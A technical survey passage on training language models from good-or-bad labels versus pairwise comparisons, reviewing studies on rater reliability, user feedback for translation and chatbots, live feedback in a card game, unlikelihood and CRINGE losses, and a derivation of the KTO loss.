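A later proof covers only rankings derived from ratings, so it does not settle the question for separate comparisons, though it seems to contradict the previous point. Wang and Shah (2019), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, showed that methods using ratings can always beat methods using only the ranking derived from them, even if raters distort the scale in arbitrary ways. By the data processing inequality, such a ranking cannot contain more information than the ratings. This limit does not apply to comparisons that people make separately,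 which may contain less noise.

None of this work collected simple good-or-bad labels. A binary label has less detail than a score from 0 to 100, but it may be easier to choose. The closest test is probably *Crowdsourcing Subjective Annotations* (Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri and colleagues, 2023), which compared pairwise judgements with the common method of labelling single items and taking a majority vote. It found less bias and error with pairwise judgements. However, a majority vote discards information a learner could use, because an item that 51% of raters approve gets the same label as one that 99% approve.

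### Reliability for translations and chatbot answers

*Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks*, a 2020 paper on learning from users of language systems, criticised researchers for promoting pairwise preferences for summarising and language modelling without evaluating their reliability. But Ziegler and colleagues had reported how often raters agreed on preferences, though not how often the same raters would have agreed on scores.

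Such a test already existed for translation. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, collected judgements of 800 English translations of sentences from German TED talks. Sixteen students rated single translations from 1 to 5, and fourteen others chose between two translations of the same sentence or stated no preference. Some items appeared twice, to check whether people agreed with themselves. Kreutzer and colleagues measured agreement by Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance:

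| Agreement (alpha) | Ratings from 1 to 5 | Pairwise choices |
|---|---|---|
| Between raters | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Between raters, after adjusting each rater's scale | 0.28 | not applicable |
| Raters with themselves | 0.40 | 0.51 |

Agreement between raters was therefore low and almost identical for the two methods. People were somewhat more consistent with themselves when comparing, but with so few raters this difference could easily be due to chance. The adjustment in the second row subtracts each person's average rating and divides by the spread of that person's ratings. It significantly improved agreement, which suggests that people used different parts of the scale, an assumption of the threshold model.

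The students found comparing translations slightly easier, but had trouble when the two were similar or similarly bad. Kreutzer and colleagues also noted that an answer of "no preference" did not show whether both translations were good or both were bad.

They then trained reward models on each kind of feedback and checked them against an automatic measure of translation errors. The rank correlation between higher reward and fewer errors was 0.22 for ratings and 0.13 for pairwise choices. Training translation systems with these reward models raised a standard quality score from 27.0 to 28.1 with ratings and to 27.8 with pairwise choices. Kreutzer and colleagues attributed the advantage largely to the reliability of the adjusted ratings. But ratings still did better when a program replaced the people, with a correlation of 0.26 compared with 0.13, so human noise can't be the whole explanation.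 The extra detail in a numerical rating probably helped, and a binary label would lose most of that detail.

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) compared the two kinds of feedback on the same chatbot answers. Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot, answered thousands of instructions. People and GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model, rated answers one at a time from 1 to 7 and separately compared pairs, with "equal" as an option. When the researchers turned the ratings into comparisons, these disagreed with the direct comparisons about 60% of the time.

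This figure sounds worse than it is, because it counts every case in which only one method produced a tie:

| Result | People (500 pairs) | GPT-3.5-Turbo (42,000 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Both methods agreed | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| Only one method gave a tie | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| The methods chose opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

People also disagree when they all use the same method. Bansal and colleagues found that one person's comparisons agreed with the majority of three others 62.7% of the time, counting a tie on only one side as half an agreement. Counted the same way, the human ratings and comparisons in the table agree 63.1% of the time. The two procedures were not identical, but the similar results suggest that ordinary disagreement between people explains much of the conflict between ratings and comparisons.

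Some of the conflict seemed to come from whether people were asked to compare answers or rate them individually. In one example, people who compared two answers preferred the one with more detail, while people who rated that answer by itself marked it down for not following the instructions. The conflicting pairs were also closer in quality than the others.

Raters scored about 80% of the answers above 4, the middle of the scale. If they had instead labeled those answers good and the rest bad, and the labels within each pair were independent, 68% of pairs would have received matching labels. By the earlier calculation, these pairs would have provided almost no information about which answer was better.

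Bansal and colleagues also trained two reward models on GPT-3.5-Turbo's feedback, one on ratings and one on comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers. They measured how often human judges preferred the result to an answer from an older OpenAI model. When the judges compared answers, the comparison-trained model raised that rate by 11.2 percentage points and the ratings-trained model by 5.3. When the judges rated each answer separately, the comparison-trained model raised it by 4.3 points and the ratings-trained model by 5. A method trained on good-or-bad labels may therefore look worse when people compare answers than when they rate each one separately.

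Noise also quickly reduces the information in a comparison. In the earlier example, if the rater accidentally picks the wrong answer 20% of the time, the information falls from 0.197 to 0.060. That is about half the information in two labels given with a threshold of 0 and no such accidents. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) cites error rates of 19% to 37% for comparisons by crowd workers.

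Gao and colleagues added errors to artificial comparisons and trained models on them with DPO. When the error rate was below 30%, raising it by ten percentage points lowered the trained model's win rate against the model it started from by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered the win rate by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped slightly when 45% of the comparisons were wrong. A large dataset can evidently make up for very noisy labels, provided the errors aren't systematic, as they might be if many raters preferred longer answers.

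### Ties and degrees of preference

The usual loss for comparisons cannot represent ties, and Bansal and colleagues removed them before training. In their human data, this would discard 31% of the comparisons. Developers sometimes also discard information about how strongly raters preferred a response. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that raters for Meta's Llama 3 models chose between four degrees of preference, from "marginally better" to "significantly better". The training then treated the top two degrees as the same and dropped comparisons with the lower two.

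Liu and colleagues instead give each judgement a number $Z$ between 0 and 1, such as 1 if the first answer is better, 0.5 for a tie and 0.75 for "slightly better". The reward model minimises

$$-Z \log \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big) - (1-Z)\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_2) - r(x,y_1)\big).$$

For $Z = 1$, this is the ordinary loss for comparisons. For $Z = 0.5$, the loss is lowest when the two rewards are equal, so training on a tie moves them closer together.

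The method assumes that the average of $Z$ equals the share of people who prefer the first answer. Suppose this share is 80%. If raters must choose a winner, $Z$ is 1 for 80% of them and 0 for the rest, so the variance is 0.16. If 60% of raters choose the first answer and 40% call a tie, which counts as 0.5, the average is still 0.8 but the variance is only 0.06, so the learner gets the same signal with less noise. Liu and colleagues prove a more general version of this advantage, and in their experiments finer scales produced more accurate reward models. Including a certain proportion of ties also helped.

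The assumption about the average is weak because raters may not use "slightly better" for cases where 75% of people would agree. Liu and colleagues suggest putting that definition in the instructions, but raters would then have to estimate public opinion, which is a different task from saying which answer they prefer.

### What unlimited data would reveal

With enough data, the noise in single labels averages out, and what remains is the difference in what each kind of label can reveal at all. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, studied this for comparisons. Suppose someone builds each pair by drawing a winner from a distribution of good answers, $p_+(y \mid x)$, and independently drawing a loser from a distribution of bad answers, $p_-(y \mid x)$. They show that the Bradley-Terry model then fits exactly, with the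 reward

$$r(x,y) = \log \frac{p_+(y \mid x)}{p_-(y \mid x)},$$

up to a constant for each prompt. An answer gets a high reward if it is much more common among the good answers than among the bad ones.

Binary labels lead to almost the same quantity. If $p_+$ and $p_-$ describe the answers that raters mark good and bad, Bayes' rule gives

$$\log \frac{P(\text{good} \mid x,y)}{P(\text{bad} \mid x,y)} = \log \frac{p_+(y \mid x)}{p_-(y \mid x)} + \log \frac{P(\text{good} \mid x)}{P(\text{bad} \mid x)}.$$

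The first term on the right is the reward a learner would recover from comparisons between good and bad answers. The second depends only on the prompt, and is 2.2 if raters mark 90% of the answers to that prompt good and −2.2 if they mark 10% good. A developer who turns labels into pairs of good and bad answers discards this second term, along with every prompt whose answers all got the same label.

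With unlimited data, then, a learner can get from labels everything it can get from these comparisons, as well as the general standard of the answers. With limited, unpaired data, the second term causes the problem that Jung and colleagues described, in which a learner treats a difference between subjects as a difference in quality. If each prompt has only one labelled answer, the learner can separate the two terms only by generalising from similar prompts.

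*Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) considers a setting that avoids this difficulty. The learner sees several answers to each training prompt, each correctly marked good or bad, and must later pick a good answer from a new set. If a model gives a good answer at least 20% of the time, for example, 24 attempts have at least a 99% chance of including one, which the learner then has to recognise.

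Whether a learner can learn from good-or-bad labels depends on which rules for "good" it has to consider possible. Suppose a list of prompts has two answers each, and for every way of choosing one answer per prompt, there is a possible rule under which the chosen answers are good and the rest are bad. Labels on some of the pairs then give no information about the others. Hanneke and colleagues prove that learning is possible if and only if there is a limit to how long such a list can be. Their learner uses the labels to train a program that compares two answers, then holds a tournament between the candidate answers.

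So even when every label is good or bad, choosing an answer depends on telling a good answer from a bad one to the same prompt. The result assumes error-free labels, so it fits automatic checkers better than people. Hanneke and colleagues leave the case of a single response per prompt to future work. For that case, Jung and colleagues had already proved a more limited result, that a loss computed from binary labels is an upper bound on DPO's loss.

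## 2017 to 2023: good-or-bad feedback in translation, dialogue and instruction following

While OpenAI trained its language models on comparisons between outputs, other researchers trained language systems on feedback about one output at a time. They did not have to pay for some of this feedback, because it came from people who were already using the systems. But users often gave too few labels, and their labels did not always depend on the quality of the language.

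### Star ratings from eBay users

Translation researchers call such a signal *bandit feedback*. The system receives a score for the one translation it shows, but not for any alternative. Until 2018, they had studied it only with simulated users. In *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018) used real feedback from eBay, which translated English product titles into Spanish. Shoppers who hovered over a translation saw the original title and could rate the translation from one to five stars. The data included 148,000 ratings of 69,412 titles. Half the titles had five stars, so many of the ratings were little more informative than a thumbs-up.

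The translations came from eBay's existing system, and the researchers used the ratings to train a different one. One of their methods maximises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Delta_i\, \bar{p}_\theta(y_i \mid x_i), \qquad \bar{p}_\theta(y_i \mid x_i) = \frac{p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)}{\sum_{j} p_\theta(y_j \mid x_j)},$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the rating of translation $y_i$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the lower sum covers the small batch of examples in the current training step. Without the division, the model could improve its total by making every translation in the data more likely, even the bad ones, because no rating is below zero. The division makes the translations in a batch compete. The researchers also subtracted the average rating so far from each rating. If the average is 0.8, a translation rated 0.6 counts as $-0.2$, and training makes it less likely. The average thus serves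 as a reference point between gains and losses.

The ratings did not help. BLEU, a standard score, measures how closely a system's translations match human ones:

| Training | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None on product titles | 28.4 |
| Star ratings as rewards | 28.2 |
| The same ratings, randomly shuffled | 28.2 |
| Imitating only translations with five stars | 34.4 |
| Imitating a random selection of the same size | 34.2 |
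| Imitating all the translations | 34.5 |

Shuffling the ratings made no difference, so the system had learned nothing from them. Imitating the five-star translations improved the system a lot, but imitating a random selection of translations worked almost as well. The system had never seen product titles before, and it benefited from the examples whatever their ratings.

To find out what was wrong with the ratings, Kreutzer and colleagues had three bilingual experts rate 1,000 of the titles again. The experts' average ratings did not correlate with the shoppers', and the experts hardly agreed with each other. For a packet of bean seeds, the shoppers' average was 1 star and the experts' was 4.66. Nobody had told the shoppers what the stars meant, and they may have been rating the product, its picture or the seller. The experts' disagreement suggests that product titles, which are often strings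 of keywords, are also hard to rate. In the study of TED talks described earlier, ratings by students who had been asked to judge the translations did improve a translation system.

A signal from shoppers' searches worked better. eBay translated a Spanish query into English, found matching products and translated their titles back into Spanish. If a shopper searched for "candado bicicleta" (bicycle lock) and clicked on a title that used "cerradura" for "lock", the click suggested that the product was right and that "candado" would have been the better word. The researchers therefore rewarded each word of a clicked title that also appeared in the query, which assigned credit to single words. With this training, 68% of the query's words appeared in the translated title, compared with 63% when the model imitated all the clicked titles. BLEU rose only from 34.4 to 34.5. The signal therefore mainly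 improved overlap with the query, which is useful for a shop but is little evidence of better translation in general.

### Votes in chatbot conversations

In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) put more than 40 small chatbots online and let people vote replies up or down as they talked. The team also computed other signals from the text, such as how positive the user's next message sounded, whether the user laughed ("ha") and how much the user wrote.

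They then trained new chatbots on 14,232 of the recorded exchanges. Each chatbot had a single signal as its reward, and a KL penalty kept it close to the original language model. Without the penalty, a chatbot whose rewards included one for asking questions asked a question in every message and wrote phrases such as "where did you say to me?"

People talked to the finished chatbots and rated them from 1 to 7 on five qualities, including fluency and empathy. The chatbot trained on users' sentiment scored 15.4 in total, and the one trained on votes scored 13.0. Although Jaques and colleagues had asked users to vote, they concluded that voting was a burden and that users had voted too rarely to provide a good training signal.

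The result did not hold up on a second language model. Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, repeated the comparison with about 45,000 exchanges and reported ratings for both models:

| Training signal | Total rating, model from 2019 | Total rating, second model |
|---|---|---|
| Users' sentiment | 15.4 | 14.4 |
| Votes | 13.0 | 14.5 |
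| Users' laughter | 13.0 | 14.3 |
| No reinforcement learning | 18.6 | 16.0 |

On the second model, votes did as well as sentiment. The margins of error were between 1.5 and 2.3 points, so chance could explain part of the gap on the first model. People rated both original models higher than any chatbot trained on one of these signals, so the experiments don't show that either signal improved a chatbot overall. The trained chatbots repeated themselves more, perhaps because they had learned to stay close to the few kinds of conversation that had earned rewards.

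The votes were still useful for choosing among the other signals. Jaques and colleagues checked which signals were higher for upvoted replies than for downvoted ones. Sentiment and laughter were, but conversation length, which researchers had often taken as a sign of a good chatbot, was not.

### Good-or-bad labels and more detailed feedback

Paying people to label every reply solves the problem of rare votes. In *Learning New Skills after Deployment*, Xu, Ung and colleagues (2022) did this with chatbots from Meta that could search the internet. Workers asked a chatbot for help with a task, such as finding healthy recipes, and marked each reply as satisfactory or not. If a reply was unsatisfactory, they described the problem in their own words and chose its cause. Depending on the cause, they then wrote a better search query, picked out the relevant search result or wrote a better reply.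 The researchers collected feedback on more than 100,000 replies, so they could compare several kinds of feedback on the same conversations.

They tried three ways of learning from the good-or-bad labels. All three need a classifier that estimates the probability that a reply is good. *Reranking* is the best-of-N method described earlier, with this estimate as the score. In *reward-based learning*, the chatbot also trains on the replies that the classifier ranked highest. The third method, *Director*, builds the classifier into the language model. For each possible next token, one part of the network gives the usual probability and another estimates whether the token would suit a good reply. The model chooses the token by combining the two numbers, so it can avoid bad replies as it writes.

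The researchers measured success by the share of replies that people found good in new conversations with two chatbots, BlenderBot 2 and SeeKeR:

| Feedback used for training | BlenderBot 2 | SeeKeR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2% | 49.3% |
| Good-or-bad labels, reranking | 36.1% | 53.7% |
| Good-or-bad labels, Director | 37.8% | 55.5% |
| Comments in the workers' own words | 37.0% | 51.3% |
| Better replies written by the workers | 40.3% | 52.2% |
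| Corrections to searches, results and replies | 42.0% | 56.7% |
| Good-or-bad labels and corrections, Director | 47.0% | 59.1% |

Good-or-bad labels were roughly as useful as written replies, which take far longer to give. They were less useful than replies for BlenderBot 2 and more useful for SeeKeR. Combining them with the most detailed feedback gave the best result for both chatbots.

However, training on good-or-bad labels alone with Director barely changed the rating out of 5 that people gave the chatbot at the end of each conversation. BlenderBot 2 scored 3.07 instead of 3.09, and SeeKeR scored 3.48 instead of 3.52. Corrections raised the ratings to 3.35 and 3.64. A chatbot trained to avoid bad replies may therefore get more replies accepted without becoming noticeably more helpful.

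Xu and colleagues warned that paid workers are a poor guide to the public, who might stop using a chatbot that kept asking for detailed feedback. Meta tested whether the public would give feedback by putting a larger chatbot on an open website. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a plan to collect users' feedback continuously and retrain the model on it in large batches. People judged 64.8% of BlenderBot 3's replies good, but this figure doesn't show the effect of training on good-or-bad labels, because the feedback used in training consisted of the workers' corrections.

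Shuster and colleagues expected two kinds of unhelpful user, those who don't care enough to give proper feedback and those who try to corrupt the chatbot. In 2016, users had taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to write offensive messages. Ju, Xu and colleagues addressed both kinds in a 2022 companion paper subtitled *Finding the helpers and ignoring the trolls*. They found that judging each user by all of their contributions worked better than judging every contribution separately. Twenty wrong labels in a row are probably not honest mistakes, though a single one could be. As with corrections for leniency, this works only for users who give many labels.

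### Live feedback in a card game

Suhr and Artzi (2022), in *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback*, returned to live training by button presses, naming TAMER and COACH as their inspiration. Those methods taught an agent one task, whereas this agent had to follow written instructions it had never seen before. The agent wrote no text, so each label applied to a movement.

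The setting was CerealBar, a game in which two players move around a three-dimensional world and earn a point for each set of three cards with different colours, shapes and numbers. A person played the leader, who plans and types instructions. The agent played the follower, which sees only what is in front of it and can step forward or back, turn left or right, or stop when it has finished an instruction. The leader could press the good or bad button at any time, and could also cancel an instruction that was going badly wrong. Cancelling counted as a bad mark. In an earlier study of the same game, *Continual Learning for Grounded Instruction Generation by Observing Human Following Behavior* (Kojima, Suhr and Artzi, 2021), the system wrote the instructions and learned from how people carried them out.

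To account for delay, Suhr and Artzi subtracted 0.2 seconds from the time of each key press and assigned the press to the action under way at the adjusted time. If one action starts at 10.0 seconds and the next at 10.8, a press at 10.9 seconds counts for the first. This is simpler than TAMER's method, which divides the credit between several actions. An action's reward $r$ is $+1$ if the action received more good marks than bad ones and $-1$ if it received more bad ones.

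Only 63% of actions received feedback this way. A leader may wait to see where the agent is going before pressing a button, so the researchers also gave each unmarked action the reward of the next marked one, up to eight actions later. If the agent turned, took three steps and then got a bad mark, the turn and the earlier steps counted as bad too. This raised the share of actions with a reward to 82%. In a check of 100 instructions, about 7% of the rewards were wrong, and the extra rewards did not increase this error rate. The rate is well below the 19% to 37% that Gao and colleagues cite for comparisons of text, probably because a wrong turn is easier to recognise than the worse of two answers.

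**Learning.** The agent started with a policy trained on 8,790 instructions from games between people. It then learned in rounds. During a round, its policy stayed fixed while people played with it. Afterwards, the researchers trained a new policy on all the data so far, with the update

$$\Delta\theta \propto c\, r\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid x, o), \qquad c = \min\!\left(1,\ \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid x, o)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(a \mid x, o)}\right).$$

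Here $x$ is the instruction, $o$ is what the agent sees, and $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the policy that chose the action $a$ during the game. Apart from $c$, this is the COACH update, since $\nabla \log \pi$ equals $\nabla \pi / \pi$. As in TAMER, the discount factor is zero. The coefficient $c$ weakens the update when an action has become less likely than it was during the game. If the old policy chose a bad action with probability 50% and the new one chooses it with 5%, then $c$ is 0.1. For the examples from games between people, $r$ and $c$ are both 1.

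Over 11 rounds, people played 3,368 games and gave 46,573 instructions, at a cost of about $16,000. The share of instructions that the agent carried out correctly rose from 66.7% to 82.1%, and the average score rose from 3.3 to 5.3 points. Some of this improvement came from the players, who learned to give instructions that the agent could follow. To measure this effect, Suhr and Artzi then randomly assigned players the first or the last version of the agent without telling them which. The first version now carried out 70.4% of instructions correctly and the last 83.6%, so most of the improvement came from changes in the agent.

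Unlike Cobot's users, these players praised the agent more as it improved. The share of actions with good marks rose from 45% to 60%, and the share with bad marks fell from 10% to 5%. But the players were paid, and the better-paid group was open only to those who gave feedback on more than 75% of their instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that unpaid users would keep giving feedback. As the labels became more one-sided, the maximum information per label, by the entropy formula in the previous section, fell from about 0.69 bits to 0.37. This may have contributed to the slower progress after the sixth round, which Suhr and Artzi attributed to the limits of their model.

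A second experiment compared different versions of the method over five rounds:

- Without the extra rewards for unmarked actions, the agent learned slightly more slowly but soon caught up.
- Without the bad marks, it got 76.8% of instructions right in the fourth round, compared with 81.0% for the full method.
- When the agent started with about a quarter of the examples, its accuracy rose from 34.8% to 64.2%, but players had a poor experience at first.
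- When the researchers added new games between people instead of feedback, the agent improved by about as much as it did with feedback from the same number of games.

The last result is the most favourable to good-or-bad labels, because a demonstration shows the right action, while a bad mark only rules out one action. The result for bad marks is harder to interpret because the researchers deleted those marks before filling in the missing rewards. An action the player had marked bad could therefore be filled in with a later good mark, and these false labels may have caused part of the harm.

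### How a language model can learn from a bad example

Language models normally learn to imitate examples by minimising $-\log p$ for each token, where $p$ is the token's probability. This works for a response with a good label. Reversing the sign for a response with a bad label makes it less likely, but the resulting loss, $\log p$, has no lower limit. Reducing the probability of a bad response from 1% to 0.01% lowers the loss by 4.6, as much as raising the probability of a good response from 1% to 100%. Training can therefore keep lowering the total loss by reducing the probability of bad responses the model would almost never write, without making good responses more likely.

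This damages the model because the same parameters produce every response. Most words in a bad answer are ordinary, and making them ever less likely there can also change their probabilities in other responses. The label also doesn't show what the model should write instead, so the probability taken from the bad answer may go to a worse one. Suhr and Artzi included the coefficient $c$ partly to prevent this problem, which they describe as exploding gradients.

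*Unlikelihood training*, which Welleck and colleagues proposed in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019), limits the push in a different way. It minimises $-\log(1-p)$ for unwanted tokens. This loss is close to zero once $p$ is small, so there is almost nothing left to gain. A language model computes a score for every token and converts the scores into probabilities, and the strength of each method can be measured by how hard it pushes down the score of a bad token. The push is $1-p$ for the reversed loss, $c\,(1-p)$ for Suhr and Artzi's rule and $p$ for unlikelihood. If the token had a probability of 50% when it received its label, the values are:

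| Present probability | Reversed loss | Suhr and Artzi's rule | Unlikelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 0.01% | 1.00 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |

The reversed loss pushes hardest when there is least reason to. The other two methods practically stop.

Welleck and colleagues designed unlikelihood training to stop models from repeating themselves. At each step, the unwanted tokens are those that have already appeared in the text, except the correct next one. The full loss, as *Multi-level Adaptive Contrastive Learning for Knowledge Internalization in Dialogue Generation* (2023) gives it, is

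$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \;-\; \alpha \sum_t \sum_{u \in C_t} \log\big(1 - p(u \mid x, y_{<t})\big),$$

where $C_t$ is the set of unwanted tokens at step $t$ and $\alpha$ sets their weight. *Implicit Unlikelihood Training* (2021) also describes a version in which the model first writes a continuation, and the loss then applies only to tokens in repeated phrases. In both cases, a program can identify the tokens at fault. A thumbs-down on a whole response doesn't identify them, so a developer who uses unlikelihood with such labels has to treat every token of the response as unwanted.

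*The CRINGE Loss* (2022) instead gives the model an alternative to each bad token. It draws another token from those that the model itself considers most likely at that point, and minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(s_{\text{other}} - s_{\text{bad}}\big),$$

where $s$ is the model's score for a token. This has the same form as the Bradley-Terry loss, so the method in effect turns a bad label into a comparison. The push on the bad token is $\sigma(s_{\text{bad}} - s_{\text{other}})$, which is 0.73 when the bad token's score is higher by 1 and 0.007 when it is lower by 5. Good responses train the model by imitation as usual. The trained model then writes new responses, a classifier labels them, and the training repeats. The weak point is the alternative, which no person has judged and which may be just as bad.

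A developer can also avoid lowering probabilities directly by adding a tag to each prompt. The model learns to imitate good responses after a "good" tag and bad responses after a "bad" tag, and users always get the version with the "good" tag. Director follows a related principle, since bad replies train only its classifier and not the part that predicts the next token. If the model learns the tagged data perfectly, Bayes' rule gives

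$$\pi(y \mid x, \text{good}) = \pi(y \mid x)\, \frac{P(\text{good} \mid x, y)}{P(\text{good} \mid x)},$$

where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is how often the response occurs in the data for that prompt. The division by $P(\text{good} \mid x)$ corrects for prompts on which nearly every response gets the same label, so this method needs no separate reference point.

But the "good" tag favors one answer over another only to the extent that raters label them differently. Suppose the two answers about the sliced apple are equally common, and raters mark A good 73% of the time and B 50% of the time. With the "good" tag, the model writes A 59% of the time. With the lenient rater from the previous section, who marks A good 98% of the time and B 95%, it writes A only 51% of the time. Ethayarajh and colleagues later compared KTO with other methods, including tag-conditioned training. KTO lowers the probability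 of bad responses directly but limits how much each label can change the model.

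## 2024: the KTO loss, step by step

Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) trains a language model directly on responses individually labelled good or bad, without a reward model or comparisons between responses. Ethayarajh and colleagues derived its loss from *prospect theory*, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to explain how people choose between uncertain sums of money. Ethayarajh's team changed the theory considerably to apply it to text, and some of KTO's most important behaviour comes from those changes.

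### How people value gains and losses

In classical economic theory, people value a gamble by weighting the usefulness of each final outcome by its probability. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, proposed instead that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that they overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones.

They measured this with 25 graduate students, who chose between gambles and sure amounts of money in three one-hour sessions. For the median student, a 10% chance of winning \$50 was worth \$9, although it pays \$5 on average, and a 90% chance was worth \$37, although it pays \$45 on average. The students were much more cautious when they could lose. The median student would accept a 50% chance of losing \$100 only if the other 50% was a win of at least \$202.

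Tversky and Kahneman summarised how people value a gain or loss of $z$ dollars with the curve

$$v(z) = \begin{cases} z^{\alpha} & \text{if } z \geq 0 \\ -\lambda\,(-z)^{\alpha} & \text{if } z < 0. \end{cases}$$

The median estimates were $\alpha = 0.88$ and $\lambda = 2.25$. With these numbers, a gain of \$100 has a value of 57.5, and a second \$100 adds only 48.4. This *diminishing sensitivity* also applies to losses. Losses also count for more than equal gains, which is called *loss aversion*. A loss of \$100 has a value of about −129, which is 2.25 times the magnitude of the value of a \$100 gain.

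### From money to text

To use such a curve for training, Ethayarajh and colleagues needed a substitute for monetary gains and losses. They chose the implicit reward without the factor $\beta$, which is the log-ratio $r_\theta(x,y)$. If it equals 5, training has made the response about 148 times as likely as it was under the reference model.

Ethayarajh and colleagues also needed a reference point. In DPO, the reference point is the losing response, because the loss compares the winning response with it. They assumed instead that people judge a response against everything else the model might write, so the reference point $z_0$ is the average log-ratio of the model's own responses, which is the KL divergence from the reference model.

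Finally, they replaced the power curve with the logistic function $\sigma$, because the exponent made the original hard to optimise, and replaced $\lambda$ with a separate weight for each kind of label. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026), which builds on KTO to train models that write programs, gives the result as

$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\, \sigma\big(\beta\,(r_\theta(x,y) - z_0)\big) & \text{if the label is good} \\ \lambda_U\, \sigma\big(\beta\,(z_0 - r_\theta(x,y))\big) & \text{if the label is bad,} \end{cases} \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\lambda_y - v(x,y)\big].$$

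$\lambda_D$ is the weight of a good ("desirable") response and $\lambda_U$ the weight of a bad ("undesirable") one. $\lambda_y$ is whichever of the two applies.

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, the reference point is 2 and both weights are 1. A response with a good label has a log-ratio of 5, which is 3 above the reference point. Its value is $\sigma(0.3) = 0.574$, and its loss is 0.426. If the same response had a bad label, its value would be 0.426 and its loss 0.574.

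To see how this changes the model, write $z = \beta\,(r_\theta - z_0)$. The gradient of the loss for one response is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = \mp\, \lambda_y\, \beta\, \sigma(z)\, \sigma(-z)\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x),$$

with a minus sign for a good label and a plus sign for a bad one. Training moves the parameters against the gradient, so a good label makes the response more likely and a bad label makes it less likely. The factor $\beta\,\sigma(z)\,\sigma(-z)$ sets how hard the label pushes. In the example it is $0.1 \times 0.574 \times 0.426 = 0.024$, just below the maximum of 0.025, which a response reaches when its log-ratio equals the reference point.

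DPO's loss has the factor $\beta\,\sigma(-u)$, where $u$ is the winner's implicit reward minus the loser's. The table compares the two factors at equal values of $z$ and $u$, for $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference point of 2:

| Log-ratio in KTO | $z$ or $u$ | KTO's factor | DPO's factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| −78 | −8 | 0.00003 | 0.100 |
| −28 | −3 | 0.005 | 0.095 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.025 | 0.050 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.024 | 0.043 |
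| 32 | 3 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 82 | 8 | 0.00003 | 0.00003 |

DPO updates the model most strongly on pairs it ranks wrongly, whereas KTO's updates shrink as a response becomes either much more or much less likely than it was under the reference model. This solves the problem of the reversed loss from the previous section, because the label on a bad response has almost no further effect once that response has become very unlikely relative to the reference model.

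### Estimating the reference point

An accurate estimate of the KL divergence would require the model to write new responses at every step of training, which is slow. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead reuse the responses in the current batch. They match each prompt with a response to another prompt and average the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs. If the average is negative, they use zero, because a KL divergence is never negative.

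Suppose a batch contains four prompts, one of them about the sliced apple. The computer might pair that prompt with a translation of a Spanish sentence and calculate how much more likely the trained model is than the reference model to give that translation as its answer. If the four mismatched log-ratios are 3, −1, 4 and 2, the reference point is their average, 2.

This is a rough substitute. The KL divergence averages over responses the model would write to a prompt, while the estimate uses responses a sensible model would not write, such as a Spanish translation in reply to a question about apples. The estimate therefore measures how far the model's probabilities have shifted on text in general. It can also be very noisy in a small batch. Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer*, the documentation for a widely used implementation, recommends processing at least four examples at a time. A developer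 whose hardware has little memory can add up the results of many smaller batches before updating the model, but each batch would still have its own poor reference point.

**Why no gradient passes through the reference point.** The reference point $z_0$ depends on the model's parameters, so training could lower the loss by moving it. Ethayarajh and colleagues prevent this by treating $z_0$ as a fixed number at each step, and report that this makes training much more stable. One possible reason comes from the formula. For a good response, the loss falls when $z_0$ falls, so the gradient through $z_0$ would pull the model back towards the reference model. For a bad response, the loss falls when $z_0$ rises, so the same gradient would push the model further away from the reference model.

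With the gradient blocked, the label alone determines whether a response becomes more or less likely, and the reference point affects only the strength of the push. At $\beta = 0.1$ this effect is usually modest. In the example, changing the reference point from 2 to 0 would leave the factor at 0.024, and raising it to 20 would reduce the factor to 0.015.

Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute KTO's success partly to its reference point, the KL divergence. If the model makes good responses more likely in a crude way that also raises the probability of much other text, the KL divergence rises too, and the loss doesn't fall. They argue that the model therefore has to learn what specifically makes the responses good. The value of the loss does behave this way, but the update treats the KL divergence as a constant, so it doesn't directly discourage crude changes. A rising reference point affects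 the update less directly, by keeping good responses on the steep part of the curve for longer and moving bad ones onto the flat part sooner.

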